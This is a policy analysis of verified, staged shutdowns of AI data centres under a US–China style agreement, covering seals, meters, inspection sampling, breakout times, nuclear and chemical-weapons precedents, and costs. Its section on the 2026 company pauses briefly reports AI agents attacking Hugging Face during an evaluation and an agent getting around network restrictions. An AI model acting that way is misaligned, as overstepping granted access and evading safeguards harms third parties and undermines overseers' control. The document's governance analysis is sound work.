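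### Five ways to take chips out of use

The restart delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Method | What still works | How inspectors check it | Restart delay | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software cap | Everything, up to a set speed or cluster size | Re-running samples of work, or relying on the chips' own reports | Minutes to hours | Yes, too easily |
| Removal of the fast links between racks | Each rack on its own, including most inference | Looking at the cables and measuring traffic on the slow links | Days to weeks | Yes |
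| Power-off under seal | Nothing in the sealed racks | Meters, seals, cameras and visits | Hours to days | Yes |
| Removal to monitored storage | Nothing, though the empty hall could house other equipment | Counting the chips and watching the store | Weeks to months | Yes, with some breakage |
| Destruction | Nothing | Watching it happen and counting the remains | Months to years, until new chips arrive | No |

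A software cap costs the least and is the least convincing. MIRI's draft agreement would let the technical body limit how fast chips operate, or at what numerical precision. Scher and Thiergart suggest chips that block training when the work is spread over more than 16 of them. They expect development to take two to five years, and doubt that the mechanism could withstand a determined adversary on existing hardware. The chips also stay powered, so inspectors still have to check what they compute. On-chip operating licences share this weakness if the owner can tamper with the chip.

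Powering racks off under seal is much easier to check, but the racks can be restarted quickly. A seal is a tag or loop that nobody can open without leaving a trace. It does not physically stop tampering. Moving the chips into storage takes more work, and they take longer to bring back. Someone could also carry off the loose chips, so they need to be counted carefully.

Destroying chips would delay a violator the longest. Scher and colleagues note that the violator would first have to build up the capacity to make chips, which is slow and conspicuous. They still don't think this clearly justifies the cost, because they believe governments can track chips and check their use. Destroying half the chips at the example site would waste about $1.6 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. It would also leave a government with nothing to switch back on if its rival cheated. Sealing or storing chips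 seems a better start for two governments that doubt each other.

### Removing cables and capping bandwidth

Another option is to keep the chips running but make them bad at training. Training needs far more communication than inference, mainly because groups of chips must constantly combine their gradients, the corrections to the model's weights computed from each batch of data.

Scher and Thiergart estimate the difference in data traffic between training and running Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, on pods of 128 H100s. During training, each pod would send and receive about 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second in each direction. A pod running the finished model takes in at most about 85 KB of text per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

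Researchers have found ways to train with far less communication, by combining gradients less often and compressing them. Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold reduction, which lowers the required bandwidth to 13.1 MB per second. They suggest a cap of 1 megabit (125 KB) per second, which would slow even this training by about 100 times but still allow inference. They also considered splitting a model's layers among the pods, which moves less data between them. Under the cap, a large model trained this way would process about 12.5 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. Even with a hundredfold improvement, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's actual training.

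Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a cruder version that governments could introduce quickly. Operators would replace the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 GB per second, with copper links at internet speeds of about 100 MB per second. Simple devices on the cables could then verify a stricter limit of about 100 KB per second for each rack. Clymer bases that limit on Google, which had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. That is about 20 KB of incoming text per second for a rack of 100 H100-equivalents. He expects engineers could implement both steps securely with a year's notice.

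Removing the cables would probably not be enough without the bandwidth cap. A link of 100 MB per second has more than seven times the bandwidth needed for training designed to use little of it, according to Scher and Thiergart's rough estimate.

With the cap at 1 megabit per second, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, and models that produce images or video might not work at all. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to watch the switch. They also suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case someone hides a transmitter inside.

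Clymer raises a more serious objection to his own proposal. In reinforcement learning, which now makes up much of training, a model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. Most of that work is inference, which the cap barely affects, so a developer could generate the attempts on its declared chips and update the model on a small hidden stock. Clymer assumes a country might hide 5% of its compute, partly because intelligence agencies' estimates of covert assets have had a median error of about 15%. He concludes that the verification prototypes he examined would hardly slow training.

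He names three stricter measures, any one of which would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

- proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computation or memory in use
- wiping the servers' memory every few minutes
- re-running samples of output so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data.

Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around these measures. When he wrote the post, after about a week of research, he knew of no prototype that met these thresholds. He later added that he thought engineers could develop them on short notice. If AI systems were already inventing new training methods, he would not count on any of the measures.

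Each rack could also still train small models by itself. One rack at the example site would need about 79 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP and 289 days for one of 10^24 FLOP. But a thousand racks could run a thousand small experiments, which might produce better algorithms that make a cap obsolete.

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some restriction on bandwidth or latency. Scher and Thiergart count the ease of reversing such a restriction as both a benefit and a weakness, since swapping the network equipment lifts it. Restricting bandwidth or latency looks useful for racks that keep running, but it can't replace switching the others off.

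### Sealing one hall

Suppose the two governments agree to stop 500 of the example site's 1,000 racks, all in one hall. The inspectors and the operator could proceed as follows:

1. **Count and tag.** The operator hands over a list of the hardware. Inspectors compare it with what is in the hall and attach a numbered tag to every rack.
2. **Isolate the electrical feed.** The operator saves the logs and shuts the servers down in an orderly way. Electricians then open and lock the breakers that supply the racks, and disconnect any backup batteries and generators.
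3. **Meter it.** Inspectors install their own meter on every circuit that enters the hall, including the small one for lights and cameras.
4. **Cut the data links.** Technicians remove the network cables to the rest of the site and to the outside. A rack that somehow received power could then not easily join a training run elsewhere.
5. **Seal.** Inspectors put numbered seals on the racks, the breakers, the openings for cables and the doors.
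6. **Install cameras.** The cameras point at the racks, to show whether anyone removes, adds or alters chips. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would probably install their own.
7. **Set a baseline.** For a week or so, inspectors record the power draw, the temperature and the camera images while the hall is idle. Otherwise nobody could tell later whether a reading of 20 kilowatts came from the lighting or from a few servers.
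8. **Inspect at random.** Inspectors return at unpredictable times and open racks that they choose on the day.

The IAEA already does something like the first step, as states give it an itemised list of the nuclear material at each facility, with its quantity, form and location. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes an equivalent for data centres that would cover chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. She rates its feasibility as low because no central body can demand such a list. Two governments could write a duty to provide the list into their agreement, but each would still have to impose it on its own companies.

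The later steps also use familiar equipment. Scher and colleagues quote an IAEA description of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

### Separating the stopped racks from the running ones

The procedure would work badly if the 500 stopped racks stood among 500 running ones. A technician repairing a running server could swap a chip with the sealed rack beside it, or run a short power cable across the aisle. Heat from the running racks would also mask heat from any stopped rack that someone restarted.

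The power draw of running racks also varies widely. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, thousands of chips started and paused together, and Scher and Thiergart cite sudden swings on the order of tens of megawatts. A 20 MW swing at the example site would equal the full power of 200 racks, so a shared meter would not reveal a handful of restarted racks.

The stopped racks need a hall with its own electrical feed, cooling and entrance, so that almost any heat, network traffic or visitor there is unusual. The operator can keep serving customers next door, and inspectors never have to walk past the running machines to reach the sealed ones, which makes spying harder. Non-AI computers should also be elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart warn that unplugging a whole data centre would stop any important work on them.

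If the racks to be stopped are scattered around the site, the operator has to move some of them first. Choosing whole halls from the start is cheaper, even if the total differs slightly from the number the negotiators wanted.

### What the meters can show

Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure the power use of a whole data centre. Measuring each chip precisely may require altering the servers. To infer how much computation the chips did, analysts would also have to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment, and each subtraction adds error. Checking whether a hall is off avoids this problem, but the meters still have to be in the right place.

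Suppose a single meter with a 1% error covers the whole example site. At 100 MW, that error is 1 MW, enough to power 10 racks, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips would take nearly eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP but only 29 days to complete one of 10^24. With half the site off, the error is still 0.5 MW, enough to power five racks.

Now suppose the stopped hall has its own meter, and its lights, cameras and dehumidifiers draw 20 kilowatts. A 1% error is then 0.2 kilowatts, less than one H100-equivalent uses. If someone restarted one rack on that feed, the reading would jump from 20 to 120 kilowatts. A meter of the same accuracy is far more useful here because it measures a small load directly.

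A violator could try to bring in power that bypasses the meter. Baker and colleagues say inspectors may need to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. Comparing the site's total supply with the sum of its circuits would not reliably expose a hidden cable, because a 1% error on the running half is 500 kilowatts and one rack needs only 100. Inspectors would have to examine the walls, floors and cable openings. A thermometer would also help, since a rack turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and 100 kilowatts would soon warm a hall whose cooling is off.

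### How many racks to open

Meters can't reveal chips that someone has taken out of the hall, because those chips no longer draw power there. Random inspections are meant to find them. If k of N sealed racks have been tampered with and inspectors open n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n racks from N. The table applies this to 30 checks among the 500 sealed racks. Its last two columns show how long the chips from those racks would need for a prohibited run at another site.

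| Racks tampered with | H100-equivalents | Chance of discovery | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Run of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (1%) | 500 | 27% | 16 years | 58 days |
| 25 (5%) | 2,500 | 80% | 3.2 years | 12 days |
| 50 (10%) | 5,000 | 96% | 1.6 years | 6 days |

Thirty checks will probably expose large-scale tampering but miss a small theft about three times out of four. To have a 95% chance of catching the small theft in one visit, inspectors would have to open 225 racks. Alternatively, they could check a new sample of 30 every week, which would raise the chance to about 96% after ten visits. A limit of 10^26 FLOP leaves plenty of time for ten visits. Under a limit of 10^24, the thief would have finished after eight visits, with about an 8% chance of going undetected.

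A violator might steal a little from many sites instead. Five racks from each of 50 such sites would add up to 25,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 116 days. But inspectors who made 30 checks at every site would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing all the thefts.

These figures assume that inspectors spot tampering whenever they check an altered rack. If they spot it only half the time, the chance of finding at least one of 50 altered racks falls from 96% to about 79%. Inspectors should therefore open each rack they check and compare the serial numbers on its chips with the original list, not just glance at the seal. They must also choose the racks themselves, at the last moment, so that the operator can't prepare those racks in advance.

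### Iran's stored centrifuges

Iran's storage of centrifuges under the 2015 nuclear deal is a precedent for taking machines out of use without destroying them. Iran removed them quickly. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* cites an analysis showing that Iran removed 4,112 basic IR-1 centrifuges from one hall at Natanz, at about 147 a day, and 160 of a more advanced type, at about six a day. Iran stored them in another hall at the same plant.

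In January 2016 the IAEA (2016) confirmed that no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges remained installed at Natanz and that the excess machines were in storage under continuous monitoring. Iran had another year to clear the excess from its Fordow plant, and the IAEA (2017) verified on 15 January 2017 that it had done so. The IAEA (2020) put the cost of verifying the whole deal, together with the wider inspection rules that Iran then applied, at €9.2 million a year, which is small by the standards of AI spending.

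Inspectors quickly detected Iran's new centrifuges, but monitoring could not keep Iran in the deal. On 5 September 2019, President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would drop its limits on centrifuge research. Two days later, Iran told the IAEA that it would install more advanced machines. Inspectors verified the same day that centrifuges were already installed or being installed, according to the IAEA (2019).

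A physical seal proved useful in a later episode, when Iran moved machines for making centrifuge parts from a workshop at Karaj to Natanz. Crisis Group quotes the agency's finding that they remained under its seal and "therefore, were not operating". The agency could not confirm whether production had begun at another workshop, in Isfahan, because Iran was withholding recordings from the agency's cameras. If the operator can withhold the images, a camera gives no assurance until inspectors get them. A data centre agreement should therefore require cameras to send their data off-site continuously and treat any interruption as an anomaly.

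### The seals at Yongbyon

North Korea gave notice before it broke the seals on its frozen plutonium facilities. On 12 December 2002, it wrote to the IAEA that it would restart the facilities and asked the agency to remove the seals and cameras (IAEA 2002). The agency's head replied the same day, urging North Korea to leave the seals and cameras in place. On 14 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*, North Korea wrote that it would remove them itself if the agency did not act.

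The IAEA (2002) reported that North Korea cut most of the seals at its reactor on 21 December 2002, then removed those on a pond holding some 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained a significant amount of plutonium. On 23 and 24 December, North Korea moved on to the fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants (IAEA, 2002). When the last inspectors left, they took the cut metal seals with them, and the IAEA no longer had any monitoring in the country.

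The seals had served their purpose, since they left no doubt about what North Korea had done. The world also had nine days' notice. But North Korea needed only four days to disable the monitoring at three facilities, and the seals did nothing to obstruct a restart.

A data centre could restart much faster than a plutonium programme. Suppose the government hosting the example site breaks the seals without warning and immediately starts a prohibited run of 10^26 FLOP on the 500 running racks. If the stopped racks join within hours, the run takes about 29 days. In the earlier example, the decision and the response take 37 days even when detection and attribution are immediate. The run would last longer than that only if the stopped half took more than 16 days to restart. A sealed, locked breaker can't cause that much delay, but moving the chips to a distant store might.

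## How to shut down a data centre in verified stages

No government is likely to move most of its chips to a distant storage site on the day it signs an agreement. It would first want to know that the inspectors are competent and that the other side is giving up just as much. It could find out by shutting down a small part of one data centre, then expanding the shutdown in steps.

### Rehearsals, standing limits and responses

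A partial shutdown can serve as a rehearsal. The operator switches a few racks off for some weeks and then back on, so that both governments can see whether the seals, meters and procedures work. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when each side measured the force of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare their methods. A rehearsal adds almost nothing to breakout time, and it should be easy to undo.

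A standing limit keeps chips off for as long as the agreement lasts to lengthen breakout time, so a slow restart is an advantage. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a looser limit, in which the United States and China would cap the gigawatts of additional data centres that can be built. Satellites can easily spot new buildings of that size, but the existing chips would all keep running.

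A shutdown can also be a response to a suspected violation, like the two-week power-off described earlier. It has to stop the right racks within hours, on a day the accuser chooses, and an innocent operator should be able to resume soon afterwards. Racks that restart quickly therefore suit this kind of shutdown, but they are nearly worthless as a standing limit. An agreement that includes both uses has to set different shutdown rules for different halls.

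Regular rehearsals could also reduce the need for accusations. If each government may choose where the next rehearsal takes place, it can pick a data hall it is worried about without accusing anyone of cheating.

### Osgood's small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for two hostile governments to begin such a process, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule whether or not the other has promised anything, and invites a similar step in return. If the other side reciprocates, the next step can be larger. Osgood also insisted that no step should weaken a country's ability to retaliate. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* recommends the same approach for the war in Ukraine.

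The usual example is President Kennedy's June 1963 announcement that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. In August, the two sides signed the treaty banning such tests. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, Kennedy knew Osgood's book and saw mistrust as a major obstacle to pursuing the two countries' shared interests. It is hard to know how much the gesture contributed to the treaty, because the governments had been negotiating for years and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both a few months earlier.

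GRIT suits two governments that both prefer restraint, but a government that wants to win the race will accept the other's concession without returning it. The first step should therefore be small enough that the government taking it can bear the loss if the other does not reciprocate. Switching off 50 of the example site's 1,000 racks for 30 days would waste about $3 million of hardware time, at the price and working life assumed earlier.

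### The chemical weapons schedule

Unilateral gestures can start a process, but a treaty needs dates. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, required states to destroy their most dangerous chemical weapons in phases:

- 1% within three years
- 20% within five years
- 45% within seven years
- everything within ten years.

The first phase was militarily trivial, but it gave states time to build their destruction plants and gave inspectors practice before the large quantities arrived. Under the convention, the order of destruction should build confidence early without reducing any party's security at any stage.

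Russia missed even the 1% deadline by three years. Both Russia and the United States missed the final deadline, even after the parties had extended it to 2012. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The delays came mostly from cost, engineering and local opposition to the plants, and the other parties tolerated them because inspectors could see the destruction continuing. Parties to a compute agreement could not tolerate such long delays if one of them could break out within weeks.

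Another difference from destroying nerve agent is that a government can switch its chips back on after shutting down half of them, so each stage also needs rules for restarting.

### A sequence for the example site

The sequence below is an untested illustration, and negotiators could defend quite different percentages and dates. The first two stages involve one site in each country. The stages from 25% onwards apply to every declared site, because a government that stopped most of one data centre and kept nine others running would have given up very little.

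| Share switched off | Verification needed | Holding period | Test for moving on | Matching step by the other party | Conditions for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hall (50 racks) | Seals, the hall's own meter, visiting inspectors | 30 days | Inspectors notice every trial restart within a day | A hall of the same size, within 30 days | At will, with 48 hours' notice |
| 10% (100 racks) | Also cameras that send images off-site, and random rack checks | 30 days | No anomaly survives a second, independent check | 10% of one site, on the same day | 7 days' notice |
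| 25% (250 racks) | Also a full chip count and taps on the running racks' outside links | 60 days | Serial numbers match, and both sides have exchanged lists of all their sites | 25% of every declared site | 14 days' notice, or at once if the other party skips its step |
| 50% (500 racks) | Chips in monitored storage, with weekly counts | 90 days | Both capitals get from alarm to decision within 30 days in a drill | 50% everywhere, or a share that gives equal breakout time | 30 days' notice, or a confirmed violation by the other party |
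| 90% (900 racks) | Distant storage, and resident inspectors who audit the running tenth | Indefinite, with a review every 90 days | No further stage; reviewers compare breakout time with response time | A share that gives equal breakout time | Joint decision, or a confirmed violation by the other party |

In the first stage, the operator would secretly restart a rack on a few days of its choosing, after telling a neutral referee. If the inspectors miss a restart, the monitoring is not ready and the hall stays at stage one. These trials would replace some guesses about detection time with measurements.

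The test at 10% allows for false alarms. With the monitors from the earlier anomaly example, a compliant site has a 10% chance of an anomaly each month. The four stages before 90% last 210 days, or about seven months, so a compliant site would have a 52% chance of at least one anomaly in that time. If any anomaly ended the process, most honest attempts would fail. If only anomalies confirmed by an independent check count, the chance of failure falls to about 7%. A confirmed anomaly should first freeze the sequence at its current stage while people investigate, because the cause might be a faulty meter and returning straight to full power would punish both sides.

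The notice periods restrain only a government that intends to follow the rules. A violator would break the seals at once and be slowed only by the physical work of getting the chips running again.

Most of this requires little new technology. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the technology behind measures that could support a halt. Periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres got the top grade, which means they face no technological hurdle. Moving chips into a few declared sites got a medium grade, and mechanisms built into chips got a low one. The three researchers work at MIRI and call the grades preliminary.

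### What each stage buys

Suppose a violator keeps a fraction a of the site running and needs a restart delay of d days for the rest. It starts a prohibited run on the running part, and the other racks join after d days. Compared with a site at full power, it has lost (1 − a) × d days of full-site work, which it has to make up at the end:

T_breakout = T_full + (1 − a) × d.

For a run of 10^26 FLOP, T_full is 29 days. The formula holds as long as the running part cannot finish the run before the other parts restart. If it can, breakout time is T_full ÷ a, however long the restart takes.

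| Share switched off | Breakout time, near-instant restart | Breakout time, 20-day restart | Breakout time if the chips never return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 10% | 29 days | 31 days | 32 days |
| 25% | 29 days | 34 days | 39 days |
| 50% | 29 days | 39 days | 58 days |
| 90% | 29 days | 47 days | 289 days |

If a site can restart almost instantly, turning off even 90% of it makes it no safer than leaving it at full power. Racks behind a sealed breaker can be restarted almost that quickly.

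None of these stages would allow enough time for the earlier 81-day response. But meters and seals on a stopped hall should reveal a restart within a day, and attribution might take two days instead of 14 because few people other than the host could have broken the seals. If the decision still takes 30 days and the response needs seven to take effect, the whole process takes 1 + 2 + 30 + 7 = 40 days. With a 20-day restart, the 90% stage then leaves a week to spare, while the 50% stage is one day too short. A restart delay of just over 22 days would make the 50% stage long enough.

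No delay would make the 25% stage sufficient, because the three-quarters still running would finish the job on their own in 39 days. Up to that point, the sequence builds confidence and provides practice, but it does not provide enough time.

A week is a thin margin. It would shrink if, for example, the violator had already started the prohibited run, undetected, on the tenth of the data centre still running. Thirty days of that work equal three days at full power, so the violator would need about 44 more days after breaking the seals. That still leaves some margin at the 90% stage, but about 69 days of undetected work would eliminate it. At the 50% stage, 30 undetected days would cut breakout time from 39 days to 24. The running racks therefore need auditors who check what they are computing, such as the resident inspectors that AI Frontiers proposes. Removing the fast cables between those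 racks, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests, would make a head start harder to get.

The restart delay is also easy to overstate, because it has to be the average over all the stopped racks, not the time until the last one is back. If the operator brings the 900 racks back evenly over 20 days, the average delay is 10 days and breakout time falls to 38 days, which is less than the response takes. Separately, if the run reaches 60% of the chips' full speed instead of 40%, T_full is 19 days and breakout time at the 90% stage is 37 days.

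An operator asked to demonstrate a restart has reason to work slowly, and a government planning to cheat could keep trucks, spare cables and technicians ready for a faster one. The agreement should therefore use an estimate of the fastest plausible restart made by the other side's engineers.

A slow sequence is also risky because algorithms may improve while it runs. If the compute needed halves every year, as in the earlier example, T_full will have fallen to about 19 days by the time the site reaches 90% after 210 days. Breakout time would then be 37 days, so the last stage would be inadequate from the day it began. The governments could respond with a restart delay of 23 days, shorter holding periods or a faster decision.

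A long restart delay also slows the injured side if it resumes work after discovering a violation, because its chips are in storage too. If both sides have equal sites and delays, the injured side would finish its run about three days after the violator if it decided to resume at once, and about 33 days after if the decision took a month. Governments that rely on the freedom to resume should prepare that decision in advance.

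### When one side starts with more chips

Equal percentages may not look fair between the United States and China because the two are not equal. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American compute at about ten times China's and equates that to a lead of one to two years. These are a commentator's estimates and may be out of date.

Suppose one country has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and the other has 100,000, and each could use its whole stock in a single run. In practice, chips scattered across sites would perform worse, so breakout would take longer than the table shows.

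| Rule | Chips left running (larger / smaller country) | Breakout time, 20-day restart | Breakout time if the chips never return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shutdown | 1,000,000 / 100,000 | 3 / 29 days | 3 / 29 days |
| Each switches off 90% | 100,000 / 10,000 | 21 / 47 days | 29 / 289 days |
| Each keeps 10,000 | 10,000 / 10,000 | 23 / 47 days | 289 / 289 days |

The smaller country would object to equal percentages because they preserve the tenfold ratio. The larger one would object to equal remaining capacity because it would have to switch off 99% of its chips and lose its lead. Yet if stored chips can return to use in 20 days, the choice between the two rules changes the larger country's breakout time by only two days. The size of its store and how quickly the country can empty it matter far more. Equal remaining capacity makes a large difference only when the restart is very slow or the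 chips no longer exist.

A third rule would aim for equal breakout times. If both countries kept 10,000 chips running, the larger one would need a restart delay of about 44 days to match the other's 47-day breakout time. It could achieve this by storing its chips further away or in more pieces. This is probably the best rule for safety, since breakout time is how long the other side has to respond. It is less attractive politically, because a president would have to explain why American chips must take longer to restart than Chinese ones.

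The Chemical Weapons Convention required Russia and the United States to destroy equal percentages of their stockpiles at each stage, even though Russia had declared much more. This worked partly because both were heading for zero, where equal percentage cuts leave equal stockpiles. If a compute agreement stops at a 90% cut, equal percentages would leave the side that started with more compute still ahead.

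### Tests of partial power reductions

Data centre operators already have some practice in reducing power use on request, for reasons unrelated to arms control. In May 2025, a test at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix cut the power use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours during the evening peak. Latitude Media reports that the partners ran four mixtures of training and inference and labelled each job by how much delay it could tolerate. Software from the startup Emerald AI then slowed or paused the flexible jobs and left the urgent ones alone.

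A later trial near London used 96 newer chips. According to Nvidia's *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity*, the system shed about 30% of the load within 30 seconds, sustained reductions for up to 10 hours, and met every target in more than 200 simulated events. Nvidia has invested in Emerald AI and supplied the chips, so this is a vendor's account of its own product.

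These tests are good evidence that an operator can reduce AI workloads quickly and in a controlled way, but weak evidence for a verified shutdown. The Phoenix cluster would fill fewer than three of the example site's racks if its chips were H100s. The team could control only the computing jobs, not the cooling or the backup power, and did not power off any hall. The chips stayed on throughout, so a violator using the same method could label its prohibited run as urgent, slow everything else, and show inspectors a real 25% fall in power. Inspectors enforcing an agreement would need to know which racks are off, and they cannot tell that from total power.

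Switching off whole halls also affects the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup supplies almost simultaneously. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. The example site would remove only 90 MW if it stopped 900 racks at once, but 50 such sites shutting down at the same treaty deadline would remove 4,500 MW. The parties should therefore stagger the shutdowns over hours or days and tell grid operators beforehand. A single suspect hall of 100 racks draws about 10 MW, so it could probably be switched off without these precautions.

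The electricity supplier can also help with verification, because it would easily notice if a site's demand suddenly went back up by 90 MW. Requiring the supplier to approve large increases would add a little to the restart delay.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September, after an agent got around network restrictions,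 OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

No outsider seems to have verified any of these pauses. The evaluation group METR independently investigated the July attack, but it studied what the agents had done, not whether training had stopped. An outsider with only a power meter could not have confirmed a pause, because a company that pauses one run can use the same chips for other work.

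The pauses make it harder to argue that leading developers could never accept stopping for a few weeks. But each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and could change its mind without breaking a promise. Companies would not have those choices in a shutdown under an agreement.

### Costs and essential services

By the end of the 50% stage, racks at the example site have sat idle for a total of 64,500 rack-days. At the hardware price used earlier and with a four-year working life, that wastes about $137 million. The 90% stage then wastes about $700 million a year. Saved electricity would offset only perhaps $47 million a year of this if power costs $60 per megawatt-hour. Lost business would be an additional cost and could easily be larger.

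The total for a whole country would be many times higher, because the later stages cover every declared site. This is one argument for better monitoring, since halls that inspectors can monitor convincingly would not have to shut down. Koopmanschap and Barten expect methods that verify what chips are doing to increase political support, because permitted work could then continue.

The operator would have to decide what to use the last 100 racks for. Hospitals, emergency services and banks may depend on some of the models, and moving those models to the remaining racks takes planning. It also takes spare capacity, since a service that runs in only one hall stops whenever that hall has a fault. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that if ordinary computers still share the site, inspectors might confirm from outside that only the AI chips are off, as long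 as the two kinds differ enough in the power or cooling they need. Military systems are harder to deal with. *Article VII*, a draft treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, would let inspectors adapt their methods to each site's sensitivity for national security, and a government could abuse that to shield a hall it wanted to misuse.

Some of the running racks could be used for safety research. In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, verified safety research on both sides extends how long cooperation is sustainable from about 19 months to about 25. But safety researchers also train models, so inspectors would have to distinguish their experiments from a prohibited run.

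An emergency clause could let the operator restart up to 20 racks for three days during, for example, a natural disaster, after telling the inspectors. An operator that invented an emergency would gain only about 0.2% of the compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run. The clause would need to limit how often anyone may use it.

### Chips that the stages do not cover

A verified shutdown applies only to chips that inspectors know about. Suppose the violator also has a hidden stock equal to a fraction h of the example site, and can combine its work with the declared site's. Breakout time becomes

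T_breakout = (T_full + (1 − a) × d) ÷ (1 + h).

At the 90% stage with a 20-day restart, a hidden stock of 10,000 H100-equivalents cuts breakout time from 47 days to 43. About 17,000 would cut it to 40, the same as the response time. A single site holding that many would draw about 17 MW, so satellites would probably detect it unless the owner disguised it, but two sites half that size might go undetected.

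Hidden chips also matter more as declared ones are switched off. If a country conceals 5% of its compute and switches off 90% of the rest, the hidden chips make up about a third of the compute still running. The search for undeclared sites should therefore be well advanced before the 50% stage, so complete lists of sites are due at 25%.

The agreement would also have to limit the production of new chips or require that they be stored, because otherwise they would soon replace the stopped ones. Barnett and colleagues give the verified shutdown of chip factories their top readiness grade, because satellites and electricity monitoring can show that a factory is idle.

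The chemical weapons record is a warning here as well, because inspectors in Russia could count only what the country had declared. In September 2017, they correctly confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stock. In March 2018, someone used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, and the British government held Russia responsible.
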